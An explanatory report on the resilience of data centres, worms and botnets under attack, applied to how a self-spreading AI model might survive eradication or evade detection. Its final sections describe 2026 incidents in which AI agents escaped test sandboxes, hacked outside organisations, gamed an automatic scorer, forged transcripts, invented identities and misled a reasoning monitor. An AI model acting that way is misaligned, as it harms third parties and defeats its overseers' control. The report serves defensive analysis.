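The zones were supposed to prevent this, but they are much too close together to protect a region's data centres in a war. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, because longer distances would slow the traffic between them. That is far enough apart to protect against local accidents such as a fire or a burst pipe.

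The war was a common cause of failure because one enemy could target every zone in a region. AWS said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

Copies further away survived. Careem, a Gulf ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz. AWS began advising customers to move their systems out of Bahrain after the first zone there was damaged in March. Reuters reports that most had done so by the time the second zone failed in April.

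Customers were lucky to have those weeks, because the first strike gave them warning and the undamaged zones kept their data accessible while they copied it. If both zones had failed on the same morning, only customers who already had backups in another region could have recovered. AWS later used backups, where they existed, to help some of the customers who had stayed, but it had no way left to recover data that existed only in the damaged zones.

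Careem's software survived because the company could run it somewhere else. The strength of the building mattered only where it kept a zone running long enough for someone to make a copy.

A large AI model would be in a similar position, except that its owner would need available chips in other data centres as well as a stored copy of the weights. Finding enough chips to run one copy should be fairly easy, but a company that served millions of users from the destroyed site might need tens of thousands, and the site's other customers would be looking for chips at the same time. An attack could therefore reduce an AI service's capacity for months while hardly affecting the model's chance of survival.

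### Which parts of a data centre can take a hit

AP notes that AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms. These keep out intruders but don't stop missiles. Since March, companies and governments in the Gulf have looked at stronger measures. The cheaper ones are jammers that throw drones off course and nets that catch them, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Air-defence systems and underground data centres are the expensive options.

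| Part | How to protect it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Nets, thicker walls, burying it | Entrances, air intakes and the staff who come and go |
| Backup power | Generators and batteries inside the protected area | Fuel deliveries, and firefighters who need the power off |
| Network links | Several buried cables on separate routes | Junctions and landing stations that the cables share |
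| Cooling | Spare pumps and chillers | Equipment that releases the heat outdoors |
| Grid supply | A second power line and substation | Overhead lines and large transformers, usually in the open |

Burying a data centre's servers does not protect its supply lines. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running the site on backup power takes some 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 large tanker trucks. Generators can keep it running through a short power cut, but an attacker who can stop the trucks can wait for the fuel to run out, just as they could wait for a robot's battery to run down.

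Cooling is harder to protect, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building turns into heat that must escape. Large sites release it through outdoor fans, cooling towers or dry coolers, which need a supply of air and so cannot be enclosed in thick concrete. If this equipment fails, operators have to shut the servers down within minutes or let them overheat.

Transformers are the slowest part to replace. In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility avoided a major blackout by routing power around the substation, but repairs took 27 days. Replacing a destroyed transformer takes much longer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, or about two and a half years. War adds to the delay, and according to Centrum.cz, the closure of the Strait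 of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to bring heavy electrical and cooling equipment into the Gulf.

Keeping spare parts on site, one of the strategies EnterpriseAM lists, is a form of hardening that speeds up repairs but does not stop a strike. For a data centre, it may be better value than concrete, since the strikes in the UAE seem to have done much of their harm through power and water.

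Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and that protecting them is possible but expensive. He had criticised building them in the Gulf before the war. The cost matters because a data centre that spends heavily on air defence has to compete with others that don't face drone attacks.

The UAE had intended to build a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but it is now considering a network of data centres across the country, along with underground and blast-resistant buildings. The plan is not final, and it is not expected to change the one-gigawatt first phase, which is already under construction. A wider network would force an attacker to hit more targets. However, all the sites would still be within range of the same drones and depend on the same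 national grid, so spreading them out would lower the common-cause risk without removing it.

None of this protects a small model running on a laptop. A hammer would destroy the laptop, and the model would survive only if somebody had another copy.

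## Computer worms and botnets that people tried to eradicate

Destroying a laptop stops a program that runs only there. But since the 1980s, defenders have repeatedly had to clear unwanted programs from thousands or millions of computers at once, and their record is the best available evidence of how distributed software holds up under attack. Researchers study the large, stubborn outbreaks and seldom write up those that died out in a week, so malware (malicious software) probably looks tougher in the literature than it usually is.

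### Two early worms

In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp described experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto with programs that spread across idle office computers to share out a task. They called these programs worms. One night a worm went wrong, and by morning computers all over the building had crashed. Whenever someone restarted a machine, the worm found it, loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency signal to stop every copy. It worked, but left them with about 100 crashed machines to restart.

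The worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released on 2 November 1988 had no such signal. It disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the Internet at the time, though that figure was little more than a guess. University programmers analysed the worm, found the security holes it used and sent each other fixes. Within days the worm was almost gone. Most of the infected machines had a professional administrator, who noticed that the machine had become very slow and wanted to get it working normally again.

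### Conficker

Twenty years later, most computers had no administrator. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw the worm exploited. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the update. By then a new version could also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so the update alone no longer kept the worm out.

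Every day, each computer infected with Conficker tried to contact 250 web addresses that the worm generated by a formula. Its operators could send new orders by registering any one of them, so defenders had to register or block them all. Microsoft, several address registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. They mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the operators reach some machines and install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

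That change made the defenders' job much harder. If they blocked any given address 99.99% of the time (an invented figure), they would block all 250 on about 98% of days, but all 50,000 on fewer than 1%. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April 2009 the operators used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. They later abandoned the botnet, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud.

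The machines were still infected. The Working Group had pointed the addresses at its own servers, a technique called sinkholing, so the machines now contacted those servers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of records of these connections to measure how fast 62 countries got rid of the worm.

Counting the machines was difficult because a sinkhole records internet addresses, and one computer may use several. German providers typically gave customers a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months. Counting addresses over a week would therefore have greatly exaggerated Germany's problem. Asghari and his colleagues instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows a fair comparison of rates.

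In each country the infection grew, levelled off as the worm ran out of vulnerable computers, then declined by a roughly constant percentage. After the peak, the number of infected machines followed

N(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number at the peak, t_P is the time of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means a fall of 37% a year. In the slowest countries the fall was about 23% a year, and in the fastest more than 50%.

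At the median rate, the number of infections halves every 18 months. The Working Group counted more than five million infected computers in 2010, and nearly a million were left in 2014. If infections had continued to halve every 18 months, the last million would have taken almost 30 years to fall to one.

The worm declined with no operators left to defend it. A free update closed its original way in, and antivirus programs could remove it. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries also ran national campaigns in which internet providers warned customers and helped them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these campaigns had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of the infection. Providers may have ignored the botnet because it no longer did anything. Two North American providers that did contact customers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly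 ignored the warnings and others soon caught the worm again. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, also received reports that cleaned machines were reinfected after a restart.

National levels of computer development and software piracy explained much more. Together they accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infection levels, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy. A likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, though a correlation between countries cannot prove this.

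In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. People with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace them. Their machines also remained open to other attackers. Up to 15% of the addresses infected with a newer program, Gameover Zeus, also had Conficker, or 6% in a day-by-day comparison. Nearly seven years after the worm appeared, DomainTools, an internet security company, still saw more than 700,000 infected addresses trying to contact it.

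### Peer-to-peer botnets

Conficker's operators relied mainly on addresses that defenders could take away. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer instead keeps a list of others and passes orders to them. Many of these botnets still use some central servers for tasks such as collecting stolen data, but seizing those servers usually achieves little because the infected computers can direct one another to replacements. Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, worked this way from 2011.

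In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues examined how well such botnets resist attack. They infiltrated all eleven that they knew to be active in November 2012, and first tried to count the infected computers in two ways. A crawler asked each infected computer for its list of others, then contacted those in turn. A sensor joined the botnet, posing as an infected computer, and waited for others to contact it.

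| Botnet | Addresses found by the crawler | Addresses found by the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |

*Results over 24 hours. The 193,495 Gameover Zeus addresses belonged to about 140,000 computers.*

Defenders who relied on the crawler would have missed about 98% of the Sality addresses. Most infected computers sit behind a home router or company firewall that blocks incoming connections. The crawler cannot reach these computers, but they can still contact the sensor. The number of infected computers also changes during the count. As many as 25,000 computers joined Gameover Zeus in a day, so defenders who cleaned machines one at a time would have struggled to keep the botnet from growing.

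To break up such a network, defenders usually get their own machines onto the lists that infected computers keep of one another, remove the entries for other infected computers, and block any backup channel the operators have prepared. Gameover Zeus made this harder. It automatically shut out machines that contacted it too aggressively, and it had a backup channel like Conficker's. It also accepted only orders with the operators' digital signature, so defenders could not order it to delete itself.

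Technical strength did not explain how long the botnets lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived, although Rossow and colleagues judged it fairly easy to break up in principle. It seems to have lasted because nobody had seriously attacked it. Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam, seems to have lasted because its operators could start again. Researchers took over its first version in September 2011 and its second in March 2012, but a third, built in much the same way, was still running that November.

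In June 2014 the FBI, police forces in other countries, security companies and university researchers finally broke up the Gameover Zeus botnet, which officials estimated had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. They corrupted the infected machines' lists of peers to redirect the machines to their own servers, and obtained court orders to block the botnet's backup addresses. The United States charged a Russian man with running the botnet, but he remained free. A new version without the peer-to-peer network appeared within six weeks.

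Many of the old machines were still infected at the end of the year, when the defenders' servers logged nearly 1.9 million addresses in six weeks. Asghari and colleagues called the operation a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown, because infected machines can rejoin a botnet if its operators find a way to reach them.

### Emotet's return

The Emotet botnet spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. It had infected more than 1.6 million machines in less than a year. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred servers, then used the botnet's own update system to distribute a program that removed Emotet from infected computers on 25 April.

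The operation against Emotet was more complete than those against Conficker and Gameover Zeus, since it dealt with the infected machines as well as the servers. But Emotet returned in November 2021, when criminals installed a new version on computers that already belonged to another botnet, TrickBot. By March 2022, researchers had counted about 130,000 infected computers. Ukrainian police had identified two people who helped run the old servers, but others who had the program and knew how to use it were still free.

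The new botnet was much smaller than the old one, at least at first, and its operators had lost about ten months, which matters if the aim is to reduce harm. But removing every copy from victims' computers did not end Emotet, because it had never existed only on those computers.

### Television boxes and other home devices

The largest recent botnets run on devices that few people think of as computers. BadBox infected cheap Android television boxes, often before anyone bought them. HUMAN Security, a company that fights online fraud, disclosed and disrupted it in 2023, and the German government took down part of it in December 2024. Its successor, BadBox 2.0, infected over 10 million devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025).

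The Kimwolf botnet used hijacked devices to knock websites offline with floods of traffic and as proxies, which let paying customers send their internet traffic through other people's home connections. It grew to 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025 and more than two million by January 2026, even though the network company Lumen blocked traffic to over 550 control servers in the same period, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026). Kimwolf shared those servers with Aisuru, a related botnet. Each time Lumen blocked one, the operators had a replacement running within hours, according to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*.

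In December 2025, unknown defenders also took down Kimwolf's web addresses at least three times. The operators responded by publishing their servers' location on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record kept on many computers, where no address registry could remove it (The Hacker News, *Kimwolf Botnet Hijacks 1.8 Million Android TVs, Launches Large-Scale DDoS Attacks*, 2025).

Closing Kimwolf's route into new devices worked better. The botnet had been reaching devices in people's homes through a security flaw at companies that sell proxy services. Synthient, a small security firm, published its research on the flaw in January 2026, and dozens of these companies fixed it. Kimwolf split into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could handle more easily.

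On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany moved against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected at least three million devices. Two months later Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) notes that the four botnets had been competing for the same vulnerable devices. A takedown can therefore help a rival. After American authorities dismantled another botnet, RapperBot, in 2025, Aisuru grew within days from about 50,000 active machines to nearly 200,000. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Aisuru picked up some of RapperBot's devices.

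In November 2026 Google and its partners shut down the servers of XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million devices, most of them television boxes. Google concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese company that made many of the boxes, had installed the malware on them and sold access to criminals. Google cut ties with the company and took legal action to seize the botnet's addresses and servers. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports Google's estimate that the operation also cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices.

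The boxes remain infected. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), after a restart the main program reinstalls itself from a protected part of the box's storage, so deleting it does not help. For most owners, the practical solution is to throw the box away. If they keep it, somebody who finds another way to reach the malware could use it again.

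### Mozi, which nobody seems to run

Mozi appeared in 2019 and over time infected up to 1.5 million routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced Mozi with a harmless program. Observers widely described this as a complete takedown.

Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen searched for the Mozi botnet in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*). Earlier studies had reported daily averages of 10,000 to 20,000 for 2019 and about 17,000 for 2022. Mozi had clearly recovered from the takedown or never disappeared, but the studies used different counting methods, so these figures do not show that the takedown achieved nothing.

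Nobody appeared to be running Mozi. Over months of observation, the researchers saw no new orders and no new versions of the program, and the most recent security flaw it used dated from 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the number of infected devices stayed steady because each one looks for others to infect. New infections began about as fast as old ones ended, so b and d in the birth–death model were almost equal.

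New hosts also kept appearing. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone connected a batch of old or obsolete devices. A program that attacks flaws from 2018 can keep spreading without updates as long as people keep connecting equipment that has those flaws.

Devices infected with Mozi exchange lists of other devices, and 83 very long-lived ones, 0.02% of the total, appeared on the lists of 71% of the others. Removing these 83 devices could disrupt communication, like removing the hubs of a scale-free network. But an infected device can attack its neighbours without consulting a list, so breaking up the network might make Mozi impossible to control and still not stop it from spreading.

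### Why some came back

| Case | People behind it | Infected machines after the takedown | Spread without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Author caught | Nearly all clean within days | Yes |
| Conficker | Abandoned it | Nearly a million after six years | Yes |
| Gameover Zeus | Chief suspect free | Many still infected six months later | No |
| Emotet | Several free | Cleaned by the police | No |
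| Mozi | No sign of them | About 12,500 a day, two years later | Yes |
| Kimwolf | Alleged operator arrested | Unknown | No, operators' servers sought out devices |

A takedown can end the operators' control of a botnet but leave the machines infected, as happened with Gameover Zeus and XCPE. The infected machines may then gradually disappear as people replace them, as happened with Conficker, or the operators may build a new botnet, as those behind Kelihos, Emotet and BadBox did. Mozi differs from all of these because nobody controls it and the number of infected machines is not falling.

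The survival of a worm or botnet seems to depend mostly on whether its operators are free and whether the owners of the infected machines are attentive. Operators who are free can usually come back, whether their botnet took its orders from central servers, like Emotet, or passed them between infected machines, like Kelihos. If the infected machines have no attentive owner, the infection can last for years without any operators. The Morris worm had neither advantage and was gone in days. A peer-to-peer design made a takedown more difficult but did not prevent the takedown of Gameover Zeus, and Conficker lasted for years after its operators lost control, even though its system was mostly central.

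These cases are few, and they differ from one another in several possible causes at once. Kimwolf is also too recent to count as a success, since its alleged operator was arrested only in May 2026. Published figures for its size range from "more than one million" devices in Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) to over two million elsewhere.

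### How an AI model differs from a worm

Slammer, a worm that swept across the Internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long. The four-gigabyte model described earlier is about ten million times larger. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 27 minutes to send the model, but only a small fraction of a second to send Slammer. The routers and video recorders that Mozi infected have far too little memory to run such a model.

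A model therefore has fewer possible hosts than a worm. Running a model also makes a laptop hot and slow, so the owner is more likely to act, even without knowing the cause, than the owner of a computer infected with Conficker.

Splitting a model across small devices gets round the memory limit, but the model then depends on every device staying infected. Mozi infections lasted 49 hours on average. If television boxes dropped out independently at that average rate, a model that needed 15 of them, like the one Anthropic tested, would lose a box about every three hours. The shortest reported time to set up a model on cheap devices was 28 hours, and the program would have to replace lost boxes much faster than that. This comparison is only rough, because malware that survives a restart, like XCPE, might keep its boxes much longer.

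Adaptability would make an AI model harder to eradicate. Mozi tries the same old flaws on every device, and Conficker could spread only by the few methods built into it. In laboratory tests, however, AI models installed software on unfamiliar hardware and planned different attacks for different targets. A model that did this reliably outside the laboratory could keep finding new hosts after defenders had fixed the flaw it first used. It might also replace lost servers within hours, as Kimwolf's operators did by hand. Arresting the people who released it would then not be enough to stop it. None of the botnets described here could adapt in these ways by itself, so the history of malware is little guide to how defenders would cope.

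### Which lessons apply to which model

Emotet is a better guide than Conficker to how a large model might survive a shutdown. Conficker lasted because it stayed on computers that nobody maintained, whereas somebody pays for the chips that run a large model and expects to use them. A stolen copy is therefore unlikely to run unnoticed in a data centre for six years. But if police shut it down and miss a drive with the weights on it, whoever has the drive can start the model again, as Emotet's operators did with their botnet. Restarting the model would still take a lot of chips, so defenders who watch the chip supply have an advantage they lacked against Emotet, which could start again on almost any Windows computer.

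Lingering infections are a more serious concern with small models, because computers that can run one are increasingly common and many of their owners ignore warnings. If a small model spread as a worm and its hosts recovered at Conficker's median rate, one in ten of those computers would still be infected after five years. Closing a shared flaw may work better than cleaning computers one by one. Against Kimwolf, defenders got further when a few dozen companies closed such a flaw than when Lumen blocked hundreds of servers. Automatic updates can close flaws on millions of computers, if the owners leave them on and the manufacturer still issues them.

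However, removal would be harder than with ordinary malware. Microsoft can delete Conficker from any computer because nobody wants it, but the weights of an open-weight model may be identical on a hijacked laptop and on one whose owner chose to download them. A removal tool would therefore have to recognise the software and instructions that make the model spread, which could be difficult if the model can rewrite them.

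Defenders often count a botnet as neutralised once its operators can no longer send orders, because the infected machines then do little except wait or spread. This measure of success works badly for AI models of either size, because a copy of a model can keep pursuing its goals when nobody is in contact with it. Cutting the connection would be enough only if the copies depended on a larger model elsewhere.

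Conficker was also predictable in a way that an AI model might not be. Once researchers had worked out its formula for generating web addresses, they knew every address it would try on any future date and could register or block those addresses beforehand. A model's next move depends on what it finds on each computer, so defenders could not draw up such a list in advance.

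## How long intruders and straying AI agents went unnoticed

Defenders who cannot predict where a program will go next have to detect it on the machines it already occupies. Every running machine uses electricity and gives off heat, and software that acts remotely has to send data over a network. These signs reveal the program only if they are strong enough to notice and someone is watching for them.

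### What gives a hidden machine away

Unwanted software often shows up in network traffic. Defenders look for connections to unfamiliar addresses, unusually large transfers, and activity from a device that should be idle. A hot, slow computer is another clue.

Electricity bills help people notice an intruder or a straying agent only when the host machine uses a lot of power. A desktop computer that runs an AI model day and night might draw 400 watts, which adds about 290 kilowatt-hours a month, or roughly $50 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A hijacked television box that draws five watts adds about 60 cents a month to the bill, most of which its owner would have paid anyway. In a rented cloud account, charges for extra computing appear on an invoice, which the customer has a good reason to read.

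A robot has a body that people can see. A robot that uses 300 watts gives off about as much heat as three people at rest, so an infrared camera can pick it out against a cold background. Its motors and rotors make noise, and anyone with several receivers can use its radio link to locate it. A robot can avoid most of these signs by standing still with its radio off, but then it does very little. Looking ordinary may work better, because nobody would search for the heat of a delivery robot on a street full of them.

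A data centre is much more conspicuous. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes and gives off a similar amount of energy as heat. Its owner has to buy chips, transformers and cooling equipment in quantities that suppliers will remember. Construction workers and technicians also know it exists, and any of them may talk.

### Could anyone hide an AI data centre?

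Satellite images can show what is happening at a data centre even if its owner says otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a Khazna-run site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The images did not always match the companies' announcements, and the study concludes that construction timetables, permits and company publications are not enough on their own. But both sites were publicly known, so the analysts knew where to look.

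Finding an unannounced site is harder. Epoch AI, a research group, searches satellite images for data centres across the United States. It told 404 Media that large ones are more likely to be reported, but that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI also says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret.

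A site drawing just under 100 megawatts could hold about 50,000 AI chips, at two kilowatts each including cooling. One running copy of the trillion-parameter model described earlier needs at most 13 chips, or 26 kilowatts, about what 20 American homes use. A satellite search might therefore expose a secret project to train a leading model or serve millions of users, but it would miss one stolen copy in a rented rack.

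BlueDot Impact's *Are you secretly training AI?* recommends concentrating on large training projects for much the same reason. It argues that an owner might hide any one sign, such as heat, power use or network traffic, but would struggle to hide them all. To take an invented figure, a project with an 80% chance of hiding each of five independent signs would hide all five only 33% of the time. In practice the signs are not independent. A site with its own gas turbines, for instance, could avoid both the grid operator's records and the wait for a grid connection. The paper is theoretical and presents no measurements.

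Somebody could rent chips instead of building anything, and split a large job into pieces too small to attract attention. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, worked out how cloud companies might spot this, using assumptions about what the companies can observe. They tested the method against a range of scenarios and judged it probably practical. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and changes in the work that AI chips do may invalidate it.

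None of these studies tested whether investigators could find a deliberately hidden computing project. The argument that a very large secret data centre could be detected rests on sound physics, but it does not give a reliable success rate.

### How long human intruders last

There is much better data on break-ins by people. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It is still down from 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*.

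Victims found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, usually because the attackers wanted money. According to longform.social, intrusions went unnoticed for a median of nine days when victims found them themselves and 25 days when outsiders reported them.

| Intrusions | Typical dwell time |
|---|---|
| All, 2015 | 146 days |
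| All, 2024 | 11 days |
| All, 2025 | 14 days |
| Espionage, 2025 | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers, 2025 | 122 days |
| Intrusions using the Brickstorm backdoor | 393 days |

*The Brickstorm figure is an average and the others are medians. A backdoor is a program that lets an intruder back in.*

If every intruder had the same chance of being discovered each day, a median of 14 days would leave only about one in 400 undiscovered after 122 days. Yet half of the spies stayed undiscovered for at least that long. The overall median therefore covers a mix of intruders, some who are easy to find or who announce themselves and others who are very good at staying hidden.

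The North Korean workers take remote jobs under false identities, so their employers give them accounts and expect to see them log in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that intruders using Brickstorm instead install it on equipment such as routers, which has little storage and cannot run ordinary security software. Many organisations also delete their activity logs after 90 days. By the time an average Brickstorm intrusion is discovered, the records of roughly its first 300 days would be gone, including any trace of how the intruder got in.

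These statistics leave out intruders whom nobody ever found. Suppose that one intrusion in five is never discovered, and that the rest are discovered at a steady rate with a median of 14 days. The true median for all intrusions would be only slightly longer, at about 20 days. But the average would have no upper limit, because it would depend on how long the undiscovered intrusions lasted.

Other biases raise Mandiant's reported dwell times. An intrusion that security software blocks within minutes seldom needs an outside investigator, so it is unlikely to be in Mandiant's figures. Dwell times also rise when defenders get better at uncovering old cases. Mandiant attributes much of the latest increase to long-running espionage and North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, twice their share the year before.

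With a median of 14 days before detection, an AI model that needed only a day to copy itself or steal a file would usually finish long before anyone noticed. To stay for months, it would have to avoid detection as well as a spy does.

### The agents of 2026

In 2026 several companies learned that AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) had broken into computers they were never supposed to access. Most of these incidents began as tests of the agents' hacking skills.

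The largest incident involved OpenAI. In July it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board inside an internal store of software packages that all the agents could use. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

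On 11 July, agents began attacking Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, and about 700 took part. They could already produce the answers to their tasks. According to METR, they were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI and announced it without describing OpenAI's role, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* dates the announcement to 16 July. It says OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in and admitted its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI thus noticed the activity 11 days after the message board appeared and six days after its traffic had dropped sharply.

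The accounts differ on how surprised OpenAI should have been. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* says the agents got out of the sandbox without OpenAI noticing. CovertSwarm, a security company, describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI caught agents passing messages through the same kind of package store, because the agents had overloaded it. OpenAI deleted the messages and rebuilt the service, but the agents had another channel within days. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents.

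OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. In each case, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic told its testing partner and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

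That search missed a set of transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. In August, Anthropic was collecting material for METR when it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 19 July | Wound down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July |
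| OpenAI agents got into Australia's Medicare system | In the months before September | OpenAI, which reported it in September | Unclear |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | The test run ended |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target | April or later | Anthropic, on 24 July | Four test runs ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | April or later | The package registry, in about an hour; Anthropic, on 24 July | The registry removed the package, and the run ended |
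| An internal Anthropic model broke into a company's application | April or later | Anthropic, on 24 July | The model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The Medicare case is the least well documented. Higgins (2026) writes in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that OpenAI had just reported several incidents from the preceding months in which agents accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete their tasks. The date of a company's announcement is weak evidence of when it found out. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, OpenAI seems to have known for months before disclosing in September that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board.

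The developer did not catch an agent in the act in any of the cases in the table. METR could not establish why so many of the OpenAI agents stopped at once on 12 July. Each Claude run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and most simply ended. The delays are not dwell times in Mandiant's sense, because the agents were inactive for most of the weeks or months before somebody noticed.

### Hiding and not being looked at

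The Claude models acted conspicuously. One scanned about 9,000 targets. Another needed an email address to register with the package registry. It tried to find money for a phone number, then gave up and found a free email service. Its package ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner at a security company, and the model used stolen login details to get further into that company's computers. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal the evidence. It was all in the transcripts, and three of the four cases came to light within about a day of somebody searching for them.

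In the search formula, the discovery rate was zero until July because nobody was inspecting the right records, and then it suddenly became very high. A machine with no ability to hide can go unnoticed for months if its owners trust the barriers meant to contain it.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its training, testing and research. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

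That is good evidence that there were not dozens more incidents, but weaker evidence that there were no others. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. Even so, few victims of human intruders could review a record nearly as complete.

Some agents did try to hide. METR found that the agents attacking Hugging Face had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had at some point disguised one command as another. These deceptions were small and meant for the automatic scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. But the same trick could mislead a human investigator. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that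 it describes as often unreliable, so it could have missed subtler forgeries.

Moody recounts that a Claude Mythos 5 agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several people to vouch for it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. According to Mint, it also reasoned that waiting briefly before posting from a false account would be more believable. The agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, first alerted the Institute. The agent was using Tor to get round a website's restrictions, which stood out because people in an office rarely need it.

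Owners can deal with unwatched agents by checking network connections before a test and reading the logs during it. Anthropic says that either precaution might have revealed its open connection sooner. An agent that disguises its actions calls for a different remedy, because it can fool someone who reads the logs.

An agent may also mislead a monitor unintentionally. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three incidents found in July. The monitors that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. This counts as concealment because the model appeared harmless.

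It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Its later assessment withdrew the strong claims about what Claude had believed, and described Mythos 5 as reckless and biased in how it interpreted the evidence. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

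### What people mean by "rogue"

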